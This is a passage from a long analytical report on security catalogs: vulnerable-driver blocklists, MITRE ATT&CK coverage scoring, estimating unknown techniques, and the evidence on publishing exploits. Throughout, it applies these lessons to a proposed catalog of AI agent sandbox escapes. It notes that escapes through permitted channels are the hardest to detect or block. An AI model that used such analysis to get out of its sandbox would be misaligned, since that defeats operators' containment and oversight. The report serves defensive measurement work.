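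Blocking rules that cover every driver in LOLDrivers can still miss vulnerable ones. Vinopal searched a year of files for signed drivers that had the same design weaknesses as the listed ones but were not in the catalog. About 1,900 candidates remained after he removed duplicates and invalid signatures. He examined only a few dozen by hand and found new vulnerabilities among them, so the number of dangerous drivers is unknown but could well exceed the number in the catalog.

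### What breaks when Microsoft blocks a driver

Microsoft is slow to block drivers partly by choice. It warns that blocking a driver can make devices or software malfunction and, in rare cases, crash Windows, so it delays some blocks while the driver's maker moves customers to a fixed version.

That can take a long time. Macrium, which makes backup software, fixed a flaw in its driver psmounterex.sys on 9 October 2023. Macrium said the flaw let an ordinary program crash the computer and could in theory have helped a skilled attacker gain more rights. Microsoft began blocking the old versions 30 months later, on 14 April 2026, and the block still surprised people. Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* warns that affected programs may fail to open backup images or restore files from them.

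The block also affected other companies' products. 2BrightSparks' *SyncBack VSS backups fail after Windows update KB5083769* describes backup jobs that had worked for months or years but stopped after the update. Three weeks after the block, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Confirms April Windows Update Affects Some Backup Systems* (2026) was still explaining to users that it was deliberate. Microsoft says the driver will stay on the list. Companies rely on backups to recover from ransomware, so some of them lost that protection when the block protected them from attacks that use the driver.

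An administrator can reduce the risk by first running a new policy in audit mode, where Windows lets drivers load but records which ones the policy would have blocked. Both Microsoft and CISA's *Detect and Block Execution of Vulnerable Drivers* recommend this. Audit mode works well for one organisation with a known set of computers, but Microsoft has to choose a default for machines whose software it cannot test in advance.

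### Whether attackers moved to unlisted drivers

A driver can be "unlisted" because Microsoft has not yet blocked it or because no defender knows about it. Most of the recent evidence concerns drivers that Microsoft had not yet blocked. Vectra AI's *A Valid Microsoft Signature Does Not Mean a Driver Is Safe* examines a 2026 campaign that used four drivers. Three of the flaws had CVE numbers before the attack, but the drivers were not yet on the blocklist, so the attackers could exploit those three flaws without having to discover them.

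Other groups change drivers often. ESET tracked almost 90 tools for disabling security software and found that 54 of them relied on a total of 35 vulnerable drivers. One tool switched to another driver with little change to the rest of its code. The Warlock gang has used at least nine drivers, including some for which ESET knew of no public exploit code. Expel's *The feature that stops BYOVD (bring your own vulnerable driver)* describes a tool from a group called The Gentlemen that loads a different obscure driver in each attack. Expel and ESET both sell security services, but their accounts are consistent with each other and with the academic work.

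Monzani and colleagues ran malware and other programs in a sandbox that records kernel activity, and saw suspicious behaviour involving 48 drivers that nobody had reported before. Much of that behaviour could have been careless programming, so 48 is an upper limit. After manual checks, they disclosed seven drivers to Microsoft, the makers and public catalogs, and in six cases they confirmed that malware had successfully abused the driver. Some were variants of drivers already known to be dangerous, which suggests that attackers can get past a list by using a variant of a driver on it.

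Even a known driver can be hard to identify by its hash. ESET cites research from February 2025 that found attackers had produced more than 2,500 variants of one driver, all with signatures that Windows accepted as valid. A list of hashes would need an entry for each variant. Blocking by name, version number or certificate covers more variants but is more likely to block harmless drivers too.

None of these studies measured driver use before and after a listing, so they can't show that blocklists caused the switching. A gang might rotate drivers because security products recognise the old ones. The studies do show that blocking one driver has limited value against attackers who have several. According to ESET, by the time attackers try to load a driver, they usually have high privileges and are seconds from starting the encryption, and if one tool fails they try another.

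Some attackers avoid flawed drivers. Palmer (2026) reports in *New Ransomware Exploits Malicious Driver to Remove Security Protection* that one gang used a driver made to do harm. ESET also counted seven tools that were simple scripts and 15 that were legitimate malware removers or other free software. A small but growing class of tools interferes with security software without touching the kernel.

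The catalog may also help attackers directly. Vinopal argues that they can wait for a new entry and start using the driver before defenders have blocked it. Microsoft's slow updates make that easier, though the argument still lacks a count of how often it happens. Ransomware attackers used the game driver before LOLDrivers listed it, so any help from the entry went to other gangs. LOLDrivers could reduce that help by removing public downloads of the drivers. Blocking rules need only the hash, so they would still work, although researchers would lose a convenient source of samples.

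### Objects that can be blocked and behaviours that must be detected

Most LOLDrivers entries identify a fixed object, such as one version of a driver, so defenders can turn them into blocking rules. Most LOLBAS entries describe a behaviour, such as using a system program to download a file, and defenders have to write detection rules for these, which also raise false alarms.

But a precise name is not always enough to block a driver. In August 2026, SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender's own driver* reported that an attacker with administrator rights could misuse a driver from Microsoft's own antivirus program without exploiting a software flaw. Nobody had seen this in a real attack, and Microsoft said it did not meet the bar for an immediate fix. The driver has an exact name and hash, but Defender uses it to remove malware, and Microsoft's blocklist covers only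 other companies' drivers. Security teams therefore have to watch how the driver is used. Blocking works when the object has a stable identity, Windows or another gatekeeper checks it before use, and its legitimate users can do without it.

Expel recommends letting only approved drivers load, which also stops drivers that nobody has listed. Microsoft recommends this too, where feasible. The organisation must then know every driver it needs, which is easier for a sandbox built for one job than for an office full of old equipment.

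Among the four classes of agent escape, broken isolation software is the closest to a vulnerable driver. An operator can block agents from starting on any version of a container program that has a known flaw. The operator is better placed than a Windows defender, because an agent inside a sandbox normally cannot choose which version confines it, and updating the software removes the old version. The block does not protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

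The same approach can often work for a misconfigured boundary. If an entry names an exact setting, a program can check for it before the agent starts and stop the launch if the setting is present. Some agents will need that setting and will break, just as the backup programs did. If an entry lists only "too many privileges", someone would have to judge each case.

Escapes through a permitted channel are behaviours, since the agent needs the channel for its work and there is no separate object to block. Escapes through a trusted program outside the sandbox can be only partly blocked. If a version of that program handles the agent's files unsafely, an operator can block that version until its maker fixes it. But nobody can block the general pattern of trusted programs handling an agent's files, because a coding agent delivers its ordinary work that way.

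## How MITRE ATT&CK is used to measure coverage

Security teams usually use ATT&CK to measure how much their defences cover. MITRE built the first version in 2013 and published it in 2015. It describes what attackers do from the first search for a target to the final damage, so it is much broader than LOLBAS or LOLDrivers. Because so many people use it to measure coverage, it offers the best evidence on whether anyone can do so well.

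### Tactics, techniques and procedures

ATT&CK has four levels. A tactic is what the attacker wants at some stage of the attack, such as getting into a network. A technique is a general way to achieve that, a sub-technique is a narrower form of it, and a procedure is what a particular group or piece of malware did. For example, the tactic Initial Access includes the technique Phishing, which has sub-techniques for attachments, links, messages through outside services and phone calls. A procedure would be one group sending a certain kind of document to its targets.

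Most coverage figures count techniques, but detection rules match procedures, and one technique can include many procedures. For example, System Binary Proxy Execution is a single ATT&CK technique in which an attacker runs hostile code through a trusted program that comes with the computer. Dozens of LOLBAS entries describe ways to do it.

According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part of ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October, that covers company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, up from 9 tactics and 96 techniques in 2015. Smaller parts cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. Version 20 also added some techniques that involve AI, although MITRE keeps a separate catalog, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

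ATT&CK includes only behaviour that defenders have repeatedly verified in real attacks, whereas LOLBAS will list a new function once a researcher has documented it. ATT&CK's rule excludes methods that attackers rarely use, but it also leaves out the newest methods. A catalog of agent escapes with the same rule would start with very few entries.

### How ATT&CK records detections

For years, each technique came with a written note on how a defender might detect it. *From Text to Telemetry* (ipninichuck, 2025), a post by a Google employee, called this the section that "every analyst read but no engineer could easily use". In October 2025, version 18 replaced the notes with two kinds of structured record. A detection strategy sets out the general approach, and an analytic gives the detection logic for one platform, such as Windows or Linux (ThaiCERT, *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version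 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection*, 2025).

Version 20 has 703 detection strategies for company networks, almost one for each of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques. It also has 1,770 analytics. Like Sigma rules, analytics need local tuning, so these numbers measure how much guidance exists, not how much protection it provides.

Revisions to the catalog can also change a coverage score when the defence has stayed the same. In April 2026, version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells customers how to find the rules whose labels no longer match. New techniques can also lower a score. A product that covered 105 techniques when ATT&CK had 191 scored 55%, but the same 105 would be 46% of today's 227. A coverage figure therefore needs the catalog's version number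 next to it.

### What endpoint products cover

In its simplest form, coverage is

*d* / *n*,

where *n* is the number of entries in the catalog and *d* is the number that the defence detects. In practice people often count an entry as detected if at least one rule has its label. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined whether that figure is a good measure of security. They took the rules of three commercial monitoring products as they stood in October 2022 and compared the labels with the 191 techniques that ATT&CK then contained. Some of the products also give each rule a risk score, which combines how serious the attack would be with how likely the alert is to be real.

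| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques with at least one rule | Coverage | Coverage from high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | no risk score |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

About half of the coverage at Splunk and Elastic came from rules that their authors rated below high risk. Analysts with a long queue may never look at the alerts from these rules. The public Sigma rules had higher simple coverage, at 79%, but that figure also fell when Virkud and colleagues removed the less important rules.

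The number of rules per covered technique varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for System Binary Proxy Execution, while roughly one technique in ten had a single rule. Simple coverage counts a technique the same in either case. Splunk's simple coverage is also only four points higher than Elastic's, even though Splunk has nearly twice as many rules.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and recorded likely reasons for the missing rules, sometimes more than one per technique. For 21 techniques, the suggested detection was ineffective, usually because it would raise too many false alarms, and MITRE itself said so for 14 of them. Another 13 techniques target systems other than the computers that the products monitor, and eight take place on somebody else's website, such as when an attacker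 reads about a company on social media. A vendor could write rules for most of these and reach a higher score, but its customers would get more false alarms and little extra protection.

A catalog of agent escapes would soon include entries that no rule can detect, since some escapes through a permitted channel leave nothing unusual in the logs. It would help if each entry named the control that could plausibly stop the escape. An operator could then calculate detection coverage over only the entries that a rule can detect, and count the others as covered if a network limit or a configuration check blocks them.

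The study's results on labelling are more worrying for anyone comparing products. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a named piece of malware or a criminal group, that at least two of the products had rules for. The products shared no technique labels for 19 of these threats and agreed completely on only one. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a criminal group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones.

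The labels also differed when the rules matched the same behaviour. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for suspicious use of nslookup, a built-in program for looking up internet addresses. The rules were almost identical, but Splunk's included one more option. Elastic labelled the behaviour as a way to control an infected machine and Splunk as a way to steal data, so an analyst's conclusion about the intruder's aim could depend on which product the company had bought. Virkud and colleagues considered both labels reasonable. ATT&CK's descriptions are general enough that one event can fit several techniques, so two products with equal coverage may detect quite different things.

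The data are four years old, and the products have surely changed since. ATT&CK's structured analytics may also have made labels more consistent, but it would take a new study to confirm this. The basic mismatch between techniques and procedures remains.

MITRE has long advised against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, and its staff told Virkud and colleagues that varied labels might even be good. That seems right when an experienced analyst uses a label to understand an alert, but varied labels become a problem when people add them up to measure coverage. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often choose products by advertised coverage and take 90% coverage to mean 90% secure.

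### Stricter ways to count

Three changes to the formula deal with different weaknesses. One is to weight each entry by how often people have seen it used. If *w* is the number of recorded uses of an entry, then

weighted coverage = (sum of *w* over detected entries) / (sum of *w* over all entries).

Another way to measure coverage is to count an entry only if somebody has carried out the technique and the alert appeared. If *t* entries pass this test, tested coverage is *t* / *n*. The strictest version also requires the alert to appear when the tester makes a small change to the technique, such as renaming a file or using another spelling of an option. If *v* entries pass both tests, robust coverage is *v* / *n*.

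Robust coverage cannot exceed tested coverage, and tested coverage cannot exceed simple coverage. Weighting can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the defence covers the common techniques or the rare ones.

Take an invented catalog of 40 agent escapes with 200 recorded uses between them. To keep the sums short, suppose that every entry in a class has been used equally often:

| Class of escape | Entries | Recorded uses per entry | Entries with a rule | Passed a test | Also passed a varied test |
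|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken isolation software | 12 | 1 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Misconfigured boundary | 14 | 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Permitted channel | 8 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Trusted program outside | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | | 30 | 20 | 8 |

Thirty of the 40 entries have a rule, so simple coverage is 75%. For the weighted version, the entries with a rule account for 12 × 1 + 13 × 4 + 2 × 12 + 3 × 6 = 106 of the 200 recorded uses, or 53%. The same defence then has six possible scores:

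| What counts as covered | Each entry counts equally | Weighted by recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| A rule exists | 75% | 53% |
| The rule passed a test | 50% | 32.5% |
| It also passed a varied test | 20% | 9.5% |

The operator should care more about the bottom row and the class where the defence is weakest than about the 75%, which a seller would presumably advertise. The weakest class is permitted channels, which make up only a fifth of the entries but almost half of the recorded uses, and no rule for them still works after a small change.

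Weighting scores by frequency introduces its own bias, because somebody must notice an escape before it can be recorded. Escapes that no rule detects will therefore tend to look rare and get too little weight, which makes the defence look better than it is. Counts from sources that don't depend on the same rules, such as incident investigations, would reduce the problem. Frequency also doesn't measure harm, and a rare escape from the host machine may matter far more than a common one that reaches a harmless website.

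An operator can easily inflate its tested coverage by changing the denominator. If the operator in this example tested 24 of its 30 rules and 20 passed, it could truthfully report a pass rate of 83%. Its tested coverage would still be 50%, because untested entries should count as uncovered.

### From an entry to a repeatable test

Testing every entry by hand would take too long to repeat often. Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of tests that the security company Red Canary started in 2017, makes it routine. Each test performs one ATT&CK technique on a small scale. It lists the technique's number, the operating systems it works on, any prerequisites, the action to perform and usually a clean-up step. An engineer runs the test on a laboratory machine, checks whether the expected alert appears, and restores the machine.

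The replay tests that Splunk and Sigma use for their rules show only that a pattern still matches. Running the technique also shows whether the computer recorded the event, whether the record reached the monitoring system, and whether the local field names are right. Running techniques weekly would catch failures like those of the seven rules that SCYTHE found had silently stopped working.

Passing a test shows only that a defense detects that test. The library may have one or several tests for a technique that attackers can carry out in dozens of ways, and a vendor can write a rule that matches the public test and little else. In its guidance, MITRE warns defenders not to assume that detecting one method of performing a technique is enough.

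MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that it runs with member companies, has tried to grade this. Its project Summiting the Pyramid, first published in 2023, scores a detection by how much an attacker would have to change to avoid it:

| Level | What the detection depends on | What the attacker must do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a value that is easy to change, such as a file name or internet address | change the value |
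| 2 | a feature of a tool the attacker brings | alter or replace the tool |
| 3 | a feature of a program already on the machine | use a different program |
| 4 | behaviour common to some ways of carrying out the technique | find another way |
| 5 | behaviour that every way of carrying out the technique needs | give up the technique |

The project also grades where the event was recorded, because an attacker can avoid or tamper with some logs more easily than others. The Certutil rule described earlier would probably fall around the middle of the scale, because an intruder can download the file with another program.

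A rule at level 5 may match far more legitimate activity than a rule at a lower level, because behaviour that every version of a technique requires is often required by harmless programs too. A catalog could record each linked rule's robustness level along with its expected false alarms, since either figure alone would be misleading.

If a catalog of agent escapes published all the small changes used to test for robust coverage, developers could tune their rules to exactly those changes. A private set that the testers replace from time to time would give a more accurate score, for the same reason that benchmarks need a held-out test set.

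### The ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE has run its own public tests of security products since 2019. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (Trifiletti) describes how the staff choose a real group of attackers, study its methods, and rebuild them as a full attack on a simulated company network. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE publishes what each one detected or blocked without ranking them. These results are much closer to a measure of tested coverage than a count of labels is.

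Each round of MITRE's evaluations tests only a small part of the ATT&CK catalog. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), the three scenarios of 2024 used 14, 16 and 31 techniques, which is at most 61 of more than 200. A vendor that detected everything in a round could advertise 100% detection, and several have. Palo Alto Networks, for example, reported 100% technique-level detection in two consecutive rounds.

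Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said after the 2024 round that buyers should not trust such claims. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes her view that the vendor has probably shown only its best results, used settings unrealistic for a working company, or treated a learning exercise as a contest. A product can detect every step of an attack if it raises an alert about nearly everything.

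MITRE has changed the test to make that harder. It began recording the number of alerts in 2024. The next round imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda, included cloud systems for the first time, and gave more weight to blocking attacks (MITRE, 2025). Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that some products raised a handful of alerts per scenario while others raised hundreds. One part of the test contained only harmless activity, and three of the 11 vendors blocked some of it. MITRE had to drop another part, which concerned changes to login systems, because an attacker's actions were too difficult to distinguish from an administrator's. A rule is unlikely to distinguish them in a real company if the test's designers couldn't do so in their own laboratory.

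Meanwhile, vendors have been leaving. About 30 took part in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to put product work first, and the other two gave similar reasons. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that taking part requires a lot of staff time and that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year. A forum where vendors helped set the test's aims had also lapsed.

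Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, was harsher and called the tests "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily to get publicity rather than to improve security. His company took part that year. Both explanations could be true, and some vendors may also have expected worse results under the new rules. Buyers can no longer use the results to compare several of the largest products, and the vendors that remain may be those that expected to do well.

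Some of the interest has moved to PIVOT, a test by the British company SE Labs. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have joined. PIVOT follows each attack from beginning to end and separates products that stopped it before serious harm from those that raised an alert but let the attacker carry on. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027. The same distinction would be useful for agents, because an alert that arrives after an agent has sent data out of its sandbox may help the investigation but hasn't contained the agent.

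### Estimating what the catalog lacks

The denominator in all of these scores is the number of entries in the catalog, which lists only known techniques. MITRE's staff told Virkud and colleagues that the most common misconception about ATT&CK is that it lists every attack technique. No one can count the unknown techniques, but their number can be estimated.

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then making another. If half of the marked fish turn up in the new catch, it probably contains about half of all the fish. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. Two people inspect the same program separately and compare their lists. If *a* is the number of defects one inspector found, *b* the number the other found, and *m* the number on both lists,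 the estimated total is

*N* = *ab* / *m*.

Suppose two teams separately searched for escapes from the same kind of sandbox, and their combined results make up the 40-entry catalog. One team found 30 escapes, the other found 25, and 15 were on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 30 escapes, so its 25 escapes are probably about half of the total. The formula gives 30 × 25 / 15 = 50, so about ten escapes are missing from the catalog. If the defence detects none of those ten, its simple coverage falls from 75% to 60%, and its robust coverage from 20% to 16%. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard 95% interval runs from about 40, which would mean that nothing is missing, to about 60.

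The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an escape on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. This is often false. If both teams read the same research and try the obvious weaknesses first, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. With 20 shared escapes instead of 15, the teams would have found 35 between them, and the estimated total would be 37.5. The catalog would look almost complete because both teams had missed the same escapes. If the teams had divided the work between them, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. The estimate would also be too high if the teams described the same escape in different words and counted it twice, which is a real risk because the vendors agreed so little on labels.

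The figures from Virkud and colleagues allow a rough check of how much this matters, because in that case the true total is known. Imagine someone who has the technique lists of the three products but has never seen ATT&CK. The lists contain 105, 100 and 92 techniques, and 138 different ones altogether. For three lists, the formula becomes

1 − 138/*N* = (1 − 105/*N*)(1 − 100/*N*)(1 − 92/*N*),

and the solution is about 142. The estimate is that four techniques are missing, when in fact 53 are.

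The vendors were choosing from a known list, so this test is harder on the method than a fair one would be. But the estimate fails because some techniques are hard for everyone to detect, and all three products leave them out. The same problem applies to escapes, since two teams that search with the same tools will both miss whatever those tools can't find. Using very different sources, such as a team of human testers and a record of real incidents, would make the estimate more reliable. When the sources are similar, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

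## What is known about publishing exploit code and attack tools

Tests like those in Atomic Red Team have to perform the attacks they test for, so publishing a library of them means publishing some attack code. The editors of a catalog of agent escapes would have to decide how much of that code to include. Security researchers have argued about the same choice since at least 2000, mostly over exploits, meaning code or instructions that take advantage of a particular flaw. Good evidence is scarcer than one would expect after so long, and AI has recently changed some of the conditions older studies assumed.

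### Four positions on release

Supporters of full disclosure want whoever finds a flaw to tell the public, even if there is no patch yet. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) explains that these supporters expect publicity to make the software's maker patch faster, since a maker told only in private can rely on secrecy and leave the flaw unfixed. They accept that attacks will increase and count on that threat to pressure the maker.

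Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious flaws in its own and other companies' software, works this way, and so does Anthropic. This gives users a chance to install a patch before attackers learn the details, and the deadline puts some pressure on the maker to fix the flaw.

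Staged release means publishing different details of a flaw at different times. Willis (2021) announced that Project Zero would hold back technical details for 30 days after a patch if the maker met its deadline. Willis (2025) added an earlier stage, in which the team names the maker, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. A typical entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the maker as Apple, the product as "Image Frameworks", the report date as 30 October 2026 and the deadline as 28 January 2027. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the added stage.

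People who favour withholding think publication helps attackers more than it protects anyone. Military and intelligence agencies have long worked on that assumption. In computer security, Rescorla argued for it in detail in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005).

The dispute over attack tools is similar. In *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Litvak (2020) writes that critics, mostly defenders, object that free tools spare attackers from developing their own. Supporters reply that the tools educate defenders, equip the testers companies hire, and bring new people into the field. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) adds that defenders can use them to test their own systems. Coordinated disclosure is not an obvious compromise for general-purpose tools, because they don't depend on a single flaw that could be patched before publication. The same is true of many agent escapes,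 including most that use a permitted channel.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime poster warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire, a law professor, sorts cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders:

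| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

The rows depend largely on how often an attacker can try. A hidden alarm may catch a burglar who gets one attempt, but someone with a copy of a program can attack it thousands of times at home and discover its hidden defenses. Swire therefore expects secrecy to do little for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption. An agent that can retry the same sandbox with little effort is in a similar position to the person with the copy. Secrecy helps more if the operator stops the agent after its first failed attempt.

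Disclosure helps defenders most when many of them need the information, nobody can share it with them without also reaching attackers, and no authority can order them all to act. The thousands of companies that now run coding agents meet these conditions. The few large AI developers meet them less well, since they can exchange details privately.

The model gives no way to calculate an answer. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post that praises the paper, points out that the model's variables are only "high" or "low". Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected the model outright on the Full Disclosure mailing list. He argued that computer security differs fundamentally from physical security, because people notice a stolen chair but may never notice a hack. This is a problem for the model because it is hard to judge what attackers already know if many break-ins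 go unnoticed.

### Rescorla's argument from rediscovery

Rescorla imagines a researcher who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it, the maker releases a patch and an announcement together, and attackers then break into computers whose owners have not installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the researcher stays silent, there is no cost unless someone finds the flaw again. An attacker who did so would use it quietly for a while, at a cost of *C*<sub>priv</sub>, until it became public and the cost *C*<sub>pub</sub> followed anyway. With *p* as the chance of rediscovery, reporting is cheaper only if

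*p* (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

If quiet use does a quarter as much damage as public use, reporting is worthwhile only when *p* is above 80%. The formula already favours disclosure, because it assumes that attackers make every rediscovery.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla used a public vulnerability database to test whether programs run out of flaws as researchers find them. If the supply is huge, two people will seldom find the same flaw. He found only weak signs that the supply shrinks. He also considered the case in which someone always finds the flaw again, after about four years on average. A later loss is usually better than an earlier one, so at a discount rate of 3% a year, silence still does less harm unless discovery by an attacker is at least 12% more damaging than disclosure. Rescorla admitted that his data were poor, and concluded only that they did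 not show that finding and disclosing flaws is worth the effort.

Rescorla's weakest assumption was that people find flaws in random order. A critic on a mailing list said his long experience suggested the opposite, and Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question needed more study. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, later obtained better data from records of more than 200 zero-days. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that they lasted 6.9 years on average and that outsiders found about 5.7% of them each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery over an average lifetime is about one in three. By Rescorla's formula, reporting a flaw is then worthwhile only if secret exploitation does at least twice the damage of public exploitation.

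AI makes the RAND figure a poor guide to the present. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that language models make it more likely that several parties find the same one. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports more rediscovery. Neither gives a rate. If *p* were 90%, reporting would be worthwhile whenever quiet use did more than a ninth as much damage as public use, and Rescorla's argument from delay would be much weaker if rediscovery took weeks. But AI also helps attackers exploit a flaw once it is public, which raises *C*<sub>pub</sub> and weakens the case for reporting.

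Together, Swire and Rescorla give fairly clear conditions under which publishing helps defenders more: attackers already know the method or will soon find it, defenders can act on what they read, and no private channel reaches enough defenders. Rescorla notes that the tradeoff changes once attackers are using a flaw, so a catalog that listed only escapes already seen in practice would avoid much of his objection.

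### What the studies measured

Bilge and Dumitras made one of the first large measurements of attacks before and after disclosure. They used records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec antivirus software, identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, and searched the download history to see when each file first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. For 15 of the 18, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

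Some of the jump at the top of that range may come from a change of measure, because the counts before disclosure are downloads of malicious files and the counts afterwards are detections by the antivirus software. The study also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Attackers sometimes hurry when they expect disclosure, and exploitation of some of these flaws might have spread anyway. The study cannot separate the effects of the announcement, the patch and the exploit code, which often came out within days of each other. It does support Rescorla's guess that far more attacks follow disclosure than precede it.

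The case for full disclosure also depends on the claim that publicity speeds up patching, and the evidence is mixed. Bilge and Dumitras cite two papers from 2004, one by Arora and colleagues and one by Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, that used methods inspired by game theory and reached opposite conclusions about whether patches would immediately follow disclosure. The results of such models depend on assumptions about a software maker's costs, so they cannot show how real companies behave.

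Few vulnerabilities get public exploit code. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, followed 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them. About 4.1% had it within a year. The median delay was two days but the mean was 91, so code usually appeared almost at once or much later. They counted published code, not attacks, so their figures don't measure how often the vulnerabilities were exploited. Some kinds of flaw were much more likely than others to get public code, which makes it risky to compare flaws that have code with flaws that don't.

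Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* compares how often attackers exploited vulnerabilities with and without public exploit code. It covers almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna, which sold vulnerability management software, commissioned the analysis from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. About 6.5% of the vulnerabilities had public exploit code, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the vulnerabilities with public code and 2.6% of those without it. Still, nearly two-thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities had no known public code.

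The report also found that attacks came 98 days earlier on average when exploit code was released before a patch rather than after it. Organisations took longer to fix their machines, averaging 63 days compared with 53 when the patch came first, and detection signatures took longer to appear. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, an earlier study of 473 exploited flaws, similarly found that attackers were ahead of defenders for nine of 15 months overall, and for 12 when exploit code preceded the patch.

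Kenna Security goes too far in concluding that early release harms defenders and in saying it ruled out every other explanation. A flaw that is easy to exploit will attract both early code and early attacks, and researchers sometimes publish code because attacks have already started. The 63 and 53 days measure how quickly customers installed fixes, so they don't test whether publicity made software companies write patches sooner. Even so, none of these comparisons favoured early release, though its supporters should have expected at least one to do so.

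To trace the use of public attack tools, Litvak searched a large collection of malware for patterns drawn from dozens of public code libraries. His map covers 129 open-source tools, whose users range from minor criminal gangs to state-backed groups, according to Information Security Buzz (2020). It shows that attackers of every level use public tools, but not what they would have done without them. A skilled group might have written its own tool with some effort, while a minor gang might have given up. Litvak also used the public code to write signatures that detect malware borrowing it, which would be much harder to do for a private tool.

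### How fast attackers now work

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the time from a patch to the first known attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) gives Mandiant's averages as 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22, five in 2023, minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. A negative figure means attacks typically began before the patch. Most of the fall came before AI was much help to attackers. The figures show how little time defenders have, but they are poor evidence about the effect of publishing, because a researcher's publication can't have caused attacks that came before it.

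Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), who covered Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) for The Record. Attackers exploited 141 of the year's flaws in those eight months, about two-thirds more per month than in 2025, when they exploited 127 over the full year. Google attributes the increase mainly to fast attacks on high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Its analysts raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to study patches, announcements and sample exploit code.

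Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found an exploit he could have used well before the public patch. This is one person's account, but if it is typical, a notice that names the product and hints at the problem can be enough to reveal the flaw.

Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their deadlines in November 2026:

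| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most reports in late 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Deadline in 2027 | 60 days, from 2 February | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, from 1 January |
| Deadline in 2028 | 30 days, from 3 January | no further change announced |
| Delay before full details after a patch | none beyond the deadline | 30 days, down from 45 |

Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about the last row. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so further secrecy gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic shortened its delay but did not drop it. If Silvanovich is right, the delay mostly keeps information from defenders, who could use the details to write detection rules. However, she calls instant exploitation an "imperfect" model of attackers, and a delay may still hinder less capable ones.

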